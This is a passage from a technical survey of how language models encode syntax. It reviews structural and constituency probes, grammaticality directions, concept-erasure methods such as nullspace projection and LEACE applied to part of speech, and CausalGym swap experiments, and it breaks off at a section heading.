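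The most damaging result comes from much simpler sentences, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", where the polar probe tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". For sentences with one phrase like "to the cabinet", incorrect trees outnumbered correct ones. Errors were more common when the two nouns were both singular or both plural, and less common in BERT, which can use context from both directions.

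Hewitt and Manning had suggested that tree distance could explain how models choose the right verb form in such sentences, because the verb is closer in the tree to its subject than to the noun in between. If the probe's distances place the wrong noun just as close to the verb, a model that still chooses "are" must be using something other than those distances. To test what it uses, researchers need to edit the activations and see which verb the model predicts.

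Diego-Simón and colleagues give several possible reasons for the failures. Most links in the training text join neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. The model may encode syntax nonlinearly, or it may not represent the structure correctly at all. However, how predictable the words were made little difference to accuracy, which favours a syntactic interpretation of the probes.

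*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the structural probe's accuracy by type of link in five models, including BERT-base and GPT-J-6B. In all five, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off. The probe did best on links that involve a small set of words, such as the auxiliary in a passive, and worst on links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them in the oven". Frequency doesn't explain the difference, since such adverbial clauses are about as common in the text as passive auxiliaries.

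Accuracy was also lower for relations whose heads had more varied word embeddings, largely independently of distance. Vigneaux and colleagues describe this as a limit on how abstractly models represent syntax. If a model encoded a relation in the same way for all words, more varied heads should not make the relation harder to find. Similarly, Houghton and colleagues found that most of the difference between a word's noun and verb uses was specific to that word. However, the link between varied heads and lower accuracy is only a correlation across about 40 relations, and relations with varied heads may be harder for other reasons.

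### Removing the help of word meaning

A reader knows where "knife" and "lid" attach from what knives and lids are used for. A probe could use the same associations, so high accuracy on ordinary text may partly reflect meaning rather than syntax.

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences with invented words. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented English-like words in the same grammatical form, where one was available, and left words like "the" and "with" in place. "The cat chases the mice" might become "The blick chorps the thrims", which has the same correct syntax tree.

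They tested the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 with two probes. One was trained directly to recover the links of the tree, and its accuracy fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that used only each word's fixed vector and position.

For the structural probe, they measured the correlation between predicted and true distances and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over that baseline fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly less than the 0.584 from joining each word to the next.

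These results show that the probes had relied on more than syntax, but they don't show that the models fail to encode it. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell decline to conclude that they do, because performance may have dropped only because the probes were trained on ordinary sentences. Performance would also drop somewhat even if a model encoded syntax perfectly. In "He blicks the thrim with a drelp", for example, "with a drelp" could attach to the verb or the noun, but the test counts only the attachment in the original sentence as correct.

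They also argue that undirected trees are too simple a target. A sentence of n words has nⁿ⁻² possible undirected trees, which is only 125 for five words, and some of these trees are much more common than others. If each link also has a direction and one of 36 types, the same five words have just over a billion possible trees.

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) used real words instead, and also trained the probes on the altered text. They replaced words with others that had the same tag, the same kind of link to their head and the same kinds of links to their dependents. For example, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier" became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier".

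Their probes looked for constituency instead of dependency links. In one task, a linear classifier received the activations of two words and had to name the smallest phrase containing both. For "box" and "lid" in the opening example, this is a noun phrase, but for "box" and "knife" it is a verb phrase. The task therefore tests exactly the kind of difference that the tags leave open. RoBERTa's results were:

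| Text used for training and testing | Accuracy | Lead over untrained BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.4% | 26.5 points |
| One third of words replaced | 78.9% | 26.2 points |
| Two thirds of words replaced | 73.7% | 25.2 points |

Accuracy fell by nearly 11 points, but the lead over an untrained network hardly changed. The untrained network must have lost almost as much, so most of the drop seems to come from losing cues in the words themselves that don't depend on training. What RoBERTa learned about phrases in training was almost as useful in nonsensical text as in the original. However, the replacement words can still indicate structure, for example when a verb usually takes an object. Some of the altered sentences may also be ungrammatical.

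Arps and colleagues then reconstructed whole trees using three linear classifiers. For each pair of neighbouring words, the classifiers predicted the smallest phrase containing both, how much deeper or shallower that phrase was than the previous pair's, and whether the first word formed a phrase by itself. The labelled F1 score, which counts a phrase as correct only if its words and label are both right, was 82.6% for RoBERTa on ordinary text and 51.4% for a BERT whose layers had random weights.

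This is better evidence of linear decodability than the structural probe provides, because each classifier only takes a weighted sum of activations. The classifiers also receive activations from just two neighbouring words at a time, so those activations have to contain information about the surrounding phrases. Constituency trees are also a demanding target, because only 54% of their groups of words appear in the corresponding dependency trees, whereas 97% of the groups in dependency trees appear in constituency trees.

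### A direction for grammaticality

Another line of work asks whether activations distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This is hard to test because ungrammatical sentences are usually improbable and language models learn to estimate probability, so a probe might be detecting probability instead of grammaticality. But an ungrammatical sentence can be more probable than a grammatical one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table", which contains a common kind of mistake and is probably more likely to occur than many long, unusual sentences without errors.

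Researchers made ungrammatical versions of 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. A linear probe trained on these crude errors separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in three English test collections better than the language model's probability for each sentence did. On pairs of grammatical sentences where only one was plausible, the probe was worse than probability at identifying the plausible one. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the sentence's probability was between 0.09 and 0.47, depending on the model and the test.

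In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (July 2026), Li and Kim used an even simpler probe. They took the last-layer activation at the end of each sentence and calculated the mean difference between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if its centred activation has a positive dot product with this vector.

Li and Kim calculated the vector from example sentences in linguistics papers and a textbook. They tested it on the 67 datasets of BLiMP, which pair grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least five percentage points. Across 25 models, the share of datasets on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

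These success rates are different from the probes' accuracy, which averaged only 66.6% for English in the five models with the strongest results, where guessing would give 50%. The direction is therefore common to many kinds of error, but it is far from a reliable test of any one sentence.

To separate grammaticality from probability, Li and Kim trained new probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable 20% and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable 20%. A probe that detected only probability should have failed on ordinary test sentences, but the largest average drop in any model was 3.19 percentage points.

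This rules out the probability of the whole sentence as the main explanation, but a probe might still detect that one word was unexpected in its context. For example, "likes" is surprising in "These dogs likes to jump", even though the sentence may be more probable than a long grammatical one. Two other tests make word-level surprise a less likely explanation. Implausible words are also surprising, yet probes trained on plausible sentences lost only 1.06 points on average when Li and Kim tested them on implausible ones. Probes for grammaticality also worked for properties such as plausibility and truth in only 11.2% of cases, compared with 55.9% across different grammatical datasets.

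Li and Kim also removed from the grammaticality vector its component along the average vector for these other properties, and the probe worked about as well as before. When they instead removed the component along an average of other grammaticality vectors, the probe could no longer distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Different grammatical errors therefore seem to shift activations in partly the same direction. This comes closer to showing linear encoding than high probe accuracy would.

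A model could have that direction without representing sentence structure linearly. "He opens the box with a knife" and "He opens the box with a lid" differ in structure, but both are grammatical, so even a perfect grammaticality detector would not distinguish them. Li and Kim acknowledge that nobody has yet established a link between this direction and representations of syntactic structure.

### From word classes to relations

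A favourable reading of these experiments is that linear decodability extends well beyond parts of speech. Weighted sums of activations recover labelled phrases, and a linear map places syntactically related words close together and gives different relations different directions. Training the language model greatly improves the results, and part of the improvement remains when the sentences make no sense. The probes may fail on links between distant words because they were trained mostly on links between nearby ones.

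Recent work suggests that activations even contain distinctions that the probe's training labels leave out. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, trained structural probes on 13 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and compared questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

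The person eating is one link away from the verb in all three questions. The probe's distance between them was longer in the second question than in the first, and shorter in the third, in every model and in most layers. The extra word "to" in the second question could explain the longer distance, but not the shorter one, because the two words are adjacent in both the first and third questions. Chen and Chin interpret the pattern using a theory in which clauses with a tensed verb form tighter units.

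A simpler explanation is that "he" can only be a subject, while "him" looks like the object of "see". To test such explanations, Chen and Chin swapped the activation of the main verb and left the words of the question unchanged. In 8 of the 13 models, the distances shifted as their theory predicts. Differences in wording can't explain those shifts, but the simpler explanation could still hold for the other five models.

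On the sceptical reading, the probes mostly detect which words are near each other and which words usually occur together. They succeed on short links and familiar phrases, and fail where structure and word order conflict, as in "The keys to the cabinet are big", where the subject of "are" is "keys" rather than the nearer noun "cabinet". Linguists need the notion of structure to explain such sentences. Chen and Chin also cite a 2025 study of 32 models by Agarwal and colleagues, in which the accuracy of structural probes did not predict how strongly the models preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. One would expect it to if the probes recovered the structure behind those preferences.

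The favourable reading is correct for phrases. The classifiers that Arps and colleagues trained are strictly linear, and they still outperformed an untrained-network baseline after most words were replaced. For links between words, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a linear map makes many short links recoverable from distances, while long links and links past a competing noun are often wrong. It is still unclear whether these errors come from the probe or the model. Diego-Simón and colleagues propose training the probes on sentences with many long links, which would help to find out, because better accuracy on new sentences of this kind would show that the activations already contained the information.

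## Erasure experiments that remove part of speech and measure the damage

Researchers can use the kind of test Harding proposed to find out whether a model needs the part-of-speech information that probes recover. They edit the activations until a probe can no longer predict part of speech, let the model finish its computation, and check whether the model's predictions get worse.

Almost any edit makes a model's predictions somewhat worse, so worse predictions after part of speech is erased don't by themselves show that the model was using it. To show that, the damage should be greater than the damage from a comparable edit unrelated to grammar, and it should be of the right kind, such as a verb where the sentence needs a noun. Rocchetti and Ferrara set a lower standard in *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, where they write that a change in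 predictions after such an erasure verifies that the model was using the information.

### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced the method that most of the early experiments used. It starts with a linear probe that has the weight matrix W. The vectors that W turns into zeros form its nullspace. The method moves every activation h to the nearest point in that space:

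new h = h − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹Wh

Multiplying the edited activation by W gives Wh − Wh = 0, so the probe can no longer use the activation to predict part of speech. A new probe may still succeed, because removing a classifier's direction can leave a difference between the class averages. The researcher then trains another probe on the edited activations, projects again, and repeats until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class. Each round can remove as many dimensions as there are classes, so 20 rounds with 12 part-of-speech tags can remove 240 dimensions.

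Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors, using words that the vectors associate with men or with women. A linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly at first, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds. The method is designed to defeat only linear classifiers, and a classifier with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

### Amnesic probing on BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They removed directions from the 768-dimensional activations of its last layer and passed the result to the step that chooses a word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

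BERT could see the word it had to predict in this experiment, so its accuracy before any edit was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
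| Named entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by fewer than 5. Elazar and colleagues then restored the tags by attaching a short vector for the correct tag to each edited activation and retraining the final step. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that losing the tags could explain the drop.

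The probes predicted where phrases start far more accurately than guessing, which would be right 59% of the time, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and damage was only about 0.09. Elazar and colleagues conclude, as Ravichander and colleagues do, that decoding a property doesn't show that the model uses it. The phrase results support this conclusion, although BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The correlation adds little support because six properties are very few, and because ranking them by damage gives exactly the same order as ranking them by the number of directions removed, which ranged from 22 to 738. Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for this second reason.

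They also repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, which is how BERT learns. Accuracy fell from 57.0% to 33.3% after they erased the 12 tags, compared with 54.6% after random removal. The damage differed greatly between word classes:

| Class of the hidden word | Before | Random removal | Targeted removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 78.0% | 72.9% | 4.3% |
| Determiner | 82.3% | 83.5% | 16.6% |
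| Verb | 46.7% | 44.9% | 35.0% |
| Noun | 42.9% | 38.9% | 34.3% |

Many of the new errors were ungrammatical. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate", "of" with "say" and "a" with "final". At 12,700 positions that held a determiner, conjunction or punctuation mark, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. One would expect this kind of damage if BERT could no longer distinguish word classes.

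The damage to determiners has another possible explanation, however. BERT's last layer scores each possible word with a dot product, so it must have a direction that raises the score of "the". Since "the" and "a" make up most determiners, a probe for determiners can find much of that direction, and deleting it would lower the score of "the" whether or not BERT has a general category of determiners. The noun class contains thousands of words, so a noun probe can't rely on one or two of them in this way, and accuracy on nouns fell far less. When Elazar and colleagues erased only the distinction between nouns and everything else, accuracy fell by 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for verbs and at most 0.9 for random directions.

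Edits to earlier layers avoid this problem, but later layers can restore what the edit removed. Elazar and colleagues left the target word visible and erased the 12 tags at each of the first seven layers in turn. Probes on the layers above were only about 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. BERT had apparently recovered most of the tags from information that remained in the activations.

### Why nullspace projection damages other information

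Nullspace projection depends on its probes finding the directions that carry part of speech and no others. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that probes can pick up other features even when those features are unnecessary for the classification. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example, which is the type Elazar and colleagues used.

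A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose the first entry of an activation is positive for nouns and negative for verbs, and the second is 1 for rare words and −1 for frequent ones:

| Word | Activation | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Rare noun | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Frequent noun | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Frequent verb | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Rare verb | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

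A probe that uses only the first entry is always right, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both entries equally is also always right, but its margin is √2, so training selects it. Projecting out its direction, (1, 1), moves the rare noun and the frequent verb to the same point. A later layer that used only word frequency can then no longer distinguish them. A researcher running an amnesic probing experiment would see performance drop and could wrongly conclude that the layer had used part of speech.

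Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained networks. They trained classifiers only on examples where a given concept had a single value, so that the classifiers did not use the concept. In one task, the classifier decided whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody" and "never". Erasing the concept should not have affected the classifier, but nullspace projection eventually reduced it to guessing whenever the concept and the correct answer were correlated in the data used for erasure. The damage came faster when the correlation was stronger.

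Elazar and colleagues partly guard against this error by also requiring more damage than random removal causes. But removing directions that a probe finds through correlated features is likely to do more damage than removing random ones, so the control may not detect the error. The risk is especially high for part of speech, which correlates with word identity, frequency, position and the neighbouring words.

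Deleting the mean difference works better in the example. The average noun is at (2, 0) and the average verb at (−2, 0), so the edit removes the first entry and leaves word frequency unchanged. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed this method, called mean projection, in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*. In their experiments, one mean projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of nullspace projection, and it changed other relations between words less.

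### LEACE and the theorem behind it

Linear erasure is complete when no linear classifier can achieve a lower loss than a constant prediction, for any loss that is convex in the classifier's scores. Such losses include cross-entropy, the usual loss for training probes. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that erasure is complete in this sense if and only if every class has the same average activation.

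One half of the proof uses the fact that, for a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average score. Because the classifier is linear, the average score is the score of the average activation. If all classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and always predicting that score works at least as well as using the classifier.

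For the other half, suppose the best classifier has all its weights at zero and so makes a constant prediction. The slope of the cross-entropy loss must then be zero for every weight, because otherwise a small change in the weights would lower the loss. For each class, that slope is proportional to the difference between the class's average activation and the average of all other activations, so all the class averages must be equal.

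The theorem is about loss, and accuracy can behave differently. If three nouns have the values −1, −1 and 2 and three verbs all have the value 0, the two classes have the same average, but a cut-off at −0.5 still classifies five of the six words correctly.

Many edits make the class averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance. It whitens the activations, projects out the directions along which the class averages differ, and then reverses the whitening:

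new h = h − Q⁻¹PQ(h − m)

Here m is the average of all activations and Q is the whitening matrix. P projects onto the directions that separate the class averages in the whitened space. If some directions have no variance, a pseudoinverse replaces Q⁻¹.

With two classes, the formula reduces to

new h = h − [w·(h − m) / w·d] d

where d is the mean difference and w is the linear discriminant direction. LEACE therefore uses both of the vectors that the section on discriminant analysis distinguished. It measures how noun-like an activation is with the discriminant and makes the correction along the mean difference.

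In that section's two-entry example, nouns and verbs differ on average only in x, while position in the sentence affects both x and y. Mean projection sets x to a constant, which also removes the information x carries about position. LEACE replaces x with 0.5 + 0.9y, the best estimate of x from y alone. Both edits make the class averages equal, but the average squared change is 0.44 for LEACE, compared with 1.25 for setting x to its overall average.

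### Repeating the BERT experiment with gentler edits

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the last-layer experiments on BERT with all three methods. The table gives the results with the target word visible. In this setting, accuracy was 94.1% before the edit.

| Tags and method | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, targeted removal |
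|---|---|---|---|
| 45 tags, nullspace projection | 765 | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| 45 tags, mean projection | 45 | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| 45 tags, LEACE | 45 | 94.0% | 71.0% |
| 12 tags, nullspace projection | 240 | 90.2% | 73.0% |
| 12 tags, mean projection | 12 | 94.1% | 86.9% |
| 12 tags, LEACE | 12 | 94.0% | 90.2% |

The original result for 45 tags did not hold. Nullspace projection had to remove 765 of the 768 directions this time, and removing as many random directions did even more harm. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal clearly did more harm than random removal for both sets of tags, and giving back the correct tags restored accuracy to nearly 97%.

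The gentler methods also give lower estimates of how much part of speech matters. Erasing the 12 tags lowered accuracy by 32 points in the original experiment but by only 4 with LEACE. When the target word was hidden, erasing the 12 tags with LEACE lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 50.4%, and erasing the 45 tags lowered it to 37.6%. The 45 tags also distinguish singular from plural nouns and the forms of verbs, so part of the larger drop comes from losing number and tense.

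When the target word was visible, LEACE again reduced accuracy mostly on determiners, conjunctions and pronouns. Accuracy did not change on verbs and rose slightly on nouns. These figures probably come from small samples, since the 67.65-point drop for determiners matches 23 words out of 34.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also measured how much each edit changed the activations. The random control removed as many directions as mean projection but changed the activations much less. With the target word hidden, the average cosine between original and edited activations was 0.78 after mean projection for 45 tags, and 0.97 after removing 45 random directions. The squared cosine is the share of an activation's squared length that survives an orthogonal projection, so mean projection removed roughly 39% and the control roughly 6%. For the 12 tags, the shares removed were about 23% and 2%. A fairer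 control would remove directions that are unrelated to part of speech but account for as much of the activation.

### Scrubbing part of speech from every layer

Because later layers can restore erased information, Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They worked from the first layer up, fitting each edit to activations that already reflected the earlier edits. Fitting all the edits on the unedited model might not have worked, since each edit changes the activations in every later layer.

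They tested seven models that predict the next token, using about 4 million tokens of text to fit the edits and another 4 million to measure the damage. An automatic tagger supplied Universal Dependencies tags. For comparison, they used spectral attribute removal (SAL), which uses an orthogonal projection to make the class averages equal and doesn't account for correlations between the entries of an activation. With two classes, SAL is the same as mean projection.

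The table shows the models' average loss in bits per byte of text. This is a logarithmic form of perplexity, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column is the loss from predicting each token by its frequency alone.

| Model | No edit | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
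| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that these models "heavily rely on linearly encoded part-of-speech information". Their evidence appears strong, since LEACE more than doubled the loss in every model, whereas random erasure made almost no difference. LEACE is the smallest edit that removes all linear information about the tags, so a large effect is harder to dismiss than one from nullspace projection.

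### Did the models lose only part of speech?

The size of the damage casts doubt on whether LEACE removed only part-of-speech information. Three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than a table of token frequencies. A model that had lost only information about word classes should still be able to use the topic of the text and the preceding words, so it should easily beat that table.

A rough calculation also suggests that the models lost much more than the ability to predict a word class. If a model could no longer predict the part of speech of the next word but was otherwise intact, its loss would rise by at most the uncertainty about the tag, which Pimentel and colleagues put at 3.61 bits for English. At about five bytes per word or punctuation mark, this is roughly 0.7 bits per byte. LEACE added between 1.04 and 2.93 bits per byte. The 0.7 figure is not a strict limit, because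 scrubbing also removes tag information about earlier words that may help a model in other ways.

The comparison with SAL shows that such side effects can be large. Both methods prevent a linear probe from detecting part of speech, but in LLaMA 7B, SAL increased the loss by 2.55 bits per byte and LEACE by only 1.04. Belrose and colleagues infer that SAL damages other useful features, and that they would have overestimated the effect of part of speech if they had used SAL alone. LEACE could also damage other features, to a lesser degree. It makes the smallest change to the activations, but that is not necessarily the smallest change to the features a model uses.

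LEACE also cannot separate part of speech from whatever is correlated with it. Suppose "the" were the only determiner in a language. To make the class averages equal, LEACE would have to move the average activation for "the" to the average for all words, so a linear classifier could no longer detect the word itself. Even a model that remembered individual words and had no concept of a determiner would then predict badly after "the". English has more determiners, but a few account for most uses. LEACE also removes differences between the class averages that come from frequency, position and preceding words.

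The random control doesn't address this objection, and it is an even smaller edit than the one in the BERT experiments. Part of speech takes up fewer than 20 of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 dimensions, and a random subspace of that size contains less than half a percent of the variance on average. A better control would give every word a random tag, as Hewitt and Liang did for probes, and erase those tags with LEACE. That edit would remove information about words without targeting grammar. If it did nearly as much damage, the original result would be weak evidence that the model relies on part of speech in particular.

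*Probing via Prompting* found a similar result by removing attention heads. For each of five linguistic properties, removing the heads most important for that property raised the language model's loss more than removing the same number of heads at random. But the paper cautions against attributing the whole rise to the property, and the same caution applies to scrubbing. Loss is an average over every kind of mistake, so it can't show whether a scrubbed model makes grammatical errors or produces nonsense.

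Belrose and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs much more validation, including tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech and measures of behaviour that show whether scrubbing changes a model in the expected way. Their results show that these models depend on the part of the activation in which the class averages differ, but don't establish how much of that dependence is on part of speech.

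### Removing narrower syntactic relations

Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, ran a test of this narrower kind. They trained small transformers to translate English into Japanese or to convert sentences into logical formulas. In the training sentences, phrases like "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child gave the pen on the table to Liam". The test sentences used such phrases in new positions, such as modifying the indirect object in "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat".

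The full translation model got 47.0% of these new sentences exactly right. Kumon and Yanaka also searched for a subset of the model's weights, called a subnetwork, that did better, and found one that got 91.4% right. They then used LEACE to erase syntactic information from every layer. Erasing all phrase boundaries reduced the subnetwork's accuracy almost to zero for both translation and logical formulas. Erasing all dependency labels did so only for logical formulas.

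Kumon and Yanaka then erased only the boundaries involved in modifying indirect objects. A model that built each sentence from its phrases should also have failed here, but the subnetwork's accuracy fell much less than that would predict. They conclude that the subnetwork relied partly on syntax and partly on some method that does not follow the sentence's structure.

They also tested whether the edit damaged other information by training a linear classifier to translate individual words from the edited activations. It translated all the content words correctly in 83.8% of sentences after phrase boundaries were removed, compared with 87.9% before, so most information about individual words remained. Similar tests would make the results for LLaMA and Pythia easier to interpret.

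The fall to nearly zero is still hard to interpret, because one wrong word makes a whole sentence count as wrong. If each of 15 words had an independent 80% chance of being right after an edit, only 3.5% of sentences would be perfect. A more convincing result comes from sentences in which the phrase modified the subject, as in "The friend in the room broke a cup". When Kumon and Yanaka erased only the phrase boundaries for modified direct objects, the subnetwork for logical formulas did considerably better on these sentences. General damage would be unlikely to improve accuracy. The model had probably learned to associate such phrases only with direct objects, and the edit weakened that association.

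These models were small and trained on artificial sentences, so the findings may not carry over to large language models. But they show how researchers can get specific evidence from erasure, by removing one relation and predicting which sentences will change.

### Information that erasure leaves behind

Erasure can also underestimate how much a model uses a property, because a linear method can leave much of the information behind. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, a probe still predicted the erased concept with 84.5% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 88.0% before and 50% for guessing. Houghton and colleagues likewise deleted the shared direction and found that separate probes for individual words could still tell noun uses from verb uses. Since transformer layers are nonlinear, they may also be able to use this information. If erasure does little damage,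 the model may have ignored the property or may have used it in a form that the edit did not remove.

Belrose and colleagues doubt that any practical method can, in general, remove nonlinear information from activations without destroying other information. In the worst case, an activation could contain the property to be erased in encrypted form, and erasing it would be at least as hard as breaking the encryption.

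A more basic difficulty is deciding what an activation without a part of speech should look like. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, uses LEACE only for medical symptoms, which a patient can lack. It treats erasure as "ill-defined" for properties such as gender and occupation, where one value can only be replaced by another. Part of speech is like gender and occupation in this respect, since every word in a sentence has one.

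*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured how such edits affect grammatical number in BERT's last layer. Separately trained probes checked whether each edit had changed the subject's number as intended (completeness) and left another noun's number alone. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Nullspace projection scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for leaving the other noun alone. A related method, which used the same kind of classifiers to push activations from singular to plural or the reverse instead of erasing the distinction, scored 1.00 and 0.72.

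The low completeness score may partly reflect the checking probes, which were not trained on activations with grammatical number erased. Canby and colleagues attribute the problem to erasure itself. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no real activation to compare with the edited one. An edit that changes the subject from singular to plural can be checked, because replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a real sentence, and the edit should produce the model's activations for that sentence.

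## Swap experiments that change one direction and watch the prediction

A swap avoids this problem with erasure, because it replaces a property's value with one from another sentence instead of removing it. For example, the CausalGym benchmark pairs the beginnings of two sentences:

- The author near the senators (next word: "is")
- The authors near the senators (next word: "are")

The noun closest to the verb is "senators" in both, so a model that matched the verb to the closest noun would predict "are" both times.

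### How a swap works

The researcher runs the model on both beginnings, with the first as the base and the second as the source. At one position and layer, the swap formula from the section on discriminant analysis then replaces the component along a direction u:

new h = h_base + ((h_source − h_base)·u)u

Suppose the component along u is −1 for "author" and 2 for "authors". The swap then adds 3u to the base activation and leaves the components orthogonal to u unchanged. The later layers process the edited activation as usual. If they use the component along u to determine the subject's number, the model should continue "The author near the senators" with "are".

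Arora and colleagues measure the effect with a log odds-ratio:

score = log [ p(is) / p(are) × p\*(are) / p\*(is) ]

Here p is a probability before the swap and p\* is the probability after it. If "is" is four times as probable as "are" before the swap and a quarter as probable afterwards, the score is log 16, or about 2.8. A swap that changes nothing scores 0.

### CausalGym

CausalGym has 29 English tasks. Four test agreement, and seven test which words a context permits, such as "any", which can follow "no consultant" but not "the consultant". Six use sentences that readers often misread at first, four test whether the model predicts another clause, and eight test links between distant words. No task contrasts nouns with verbs, so the results show how models use syntactic information in general, not how they use part of speech.

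For each task, Arora and colleagues generated 200 pairs from templates and used each pair both ways, giving 400 training examples. They tested the swaps on 100 other examples. They found a separate direction for every layer and position in nine Pythia models, took the best position in each layer and averaged over the layers.

The experiments compared seven ways of choosing the direction. Distributed alignment search starts with a random direction and adjusts it by gradient descent until swaps along it produce the source's next word. It is the only method that uses the model's predictions. The probe, the mean difference and the discriminant use only activations and labels. Principal component analysis and clustering into two groups use activations without labels, and the last method picks a direction at random. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters.

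| Direction | Score | Score above arbitrary-word control |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment search | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Mean difference | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Two clusters | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| First principal component | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Whole activation replaced | 4.20 | 4.36 |

The control replaces the correct next words with arbitrary ones. For example, a swap from singular to plural might have to make the model predict "give" instead of "dog". The choice between those words is unrelated to the number of a noun, yet alignment search does well on this task too. Once Arora and colleagues subtract the control score, alignment search scores below the probe and the mean difference. It even finds directions that affect the predictions of an untrained model.

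Alignment search also has more than twice the effect of replacing the whole activation with the source's. A swap along one direction never moves the activation further than full replacement, so its greater effect must come from leaving out parts of the source's activation that would have counteracted it, or from creating a combination that neither sentence would produce. The gap is small for subject–verb agreement, where alignment search scores between 4.9 and 5.8 and full replacement between 4.6 and 5.6. It is largest for sentences that are easy to misanalyse. On pairs like "The infant who was brought the sandwich from the kitchen" and "The infant brought the sandwich from the kitchen", alignment search scores 17.0 and full replacement 4.6.

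The scores for the probe and the mean difference are better evidence that models use linear syntactic information. Neither method fits its direction to the model's output, so neither can search for an edit that happens to work. On one agreement task, with prompts like "The guard that the customers hated", the probe scores higher than alignment search (6.2 against 5.8). In Pythia 6.9B, a single direction fitted only to distinguish singular from plural subjects is therefore enough to change the verb.

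### Why the discriminant has so little effect

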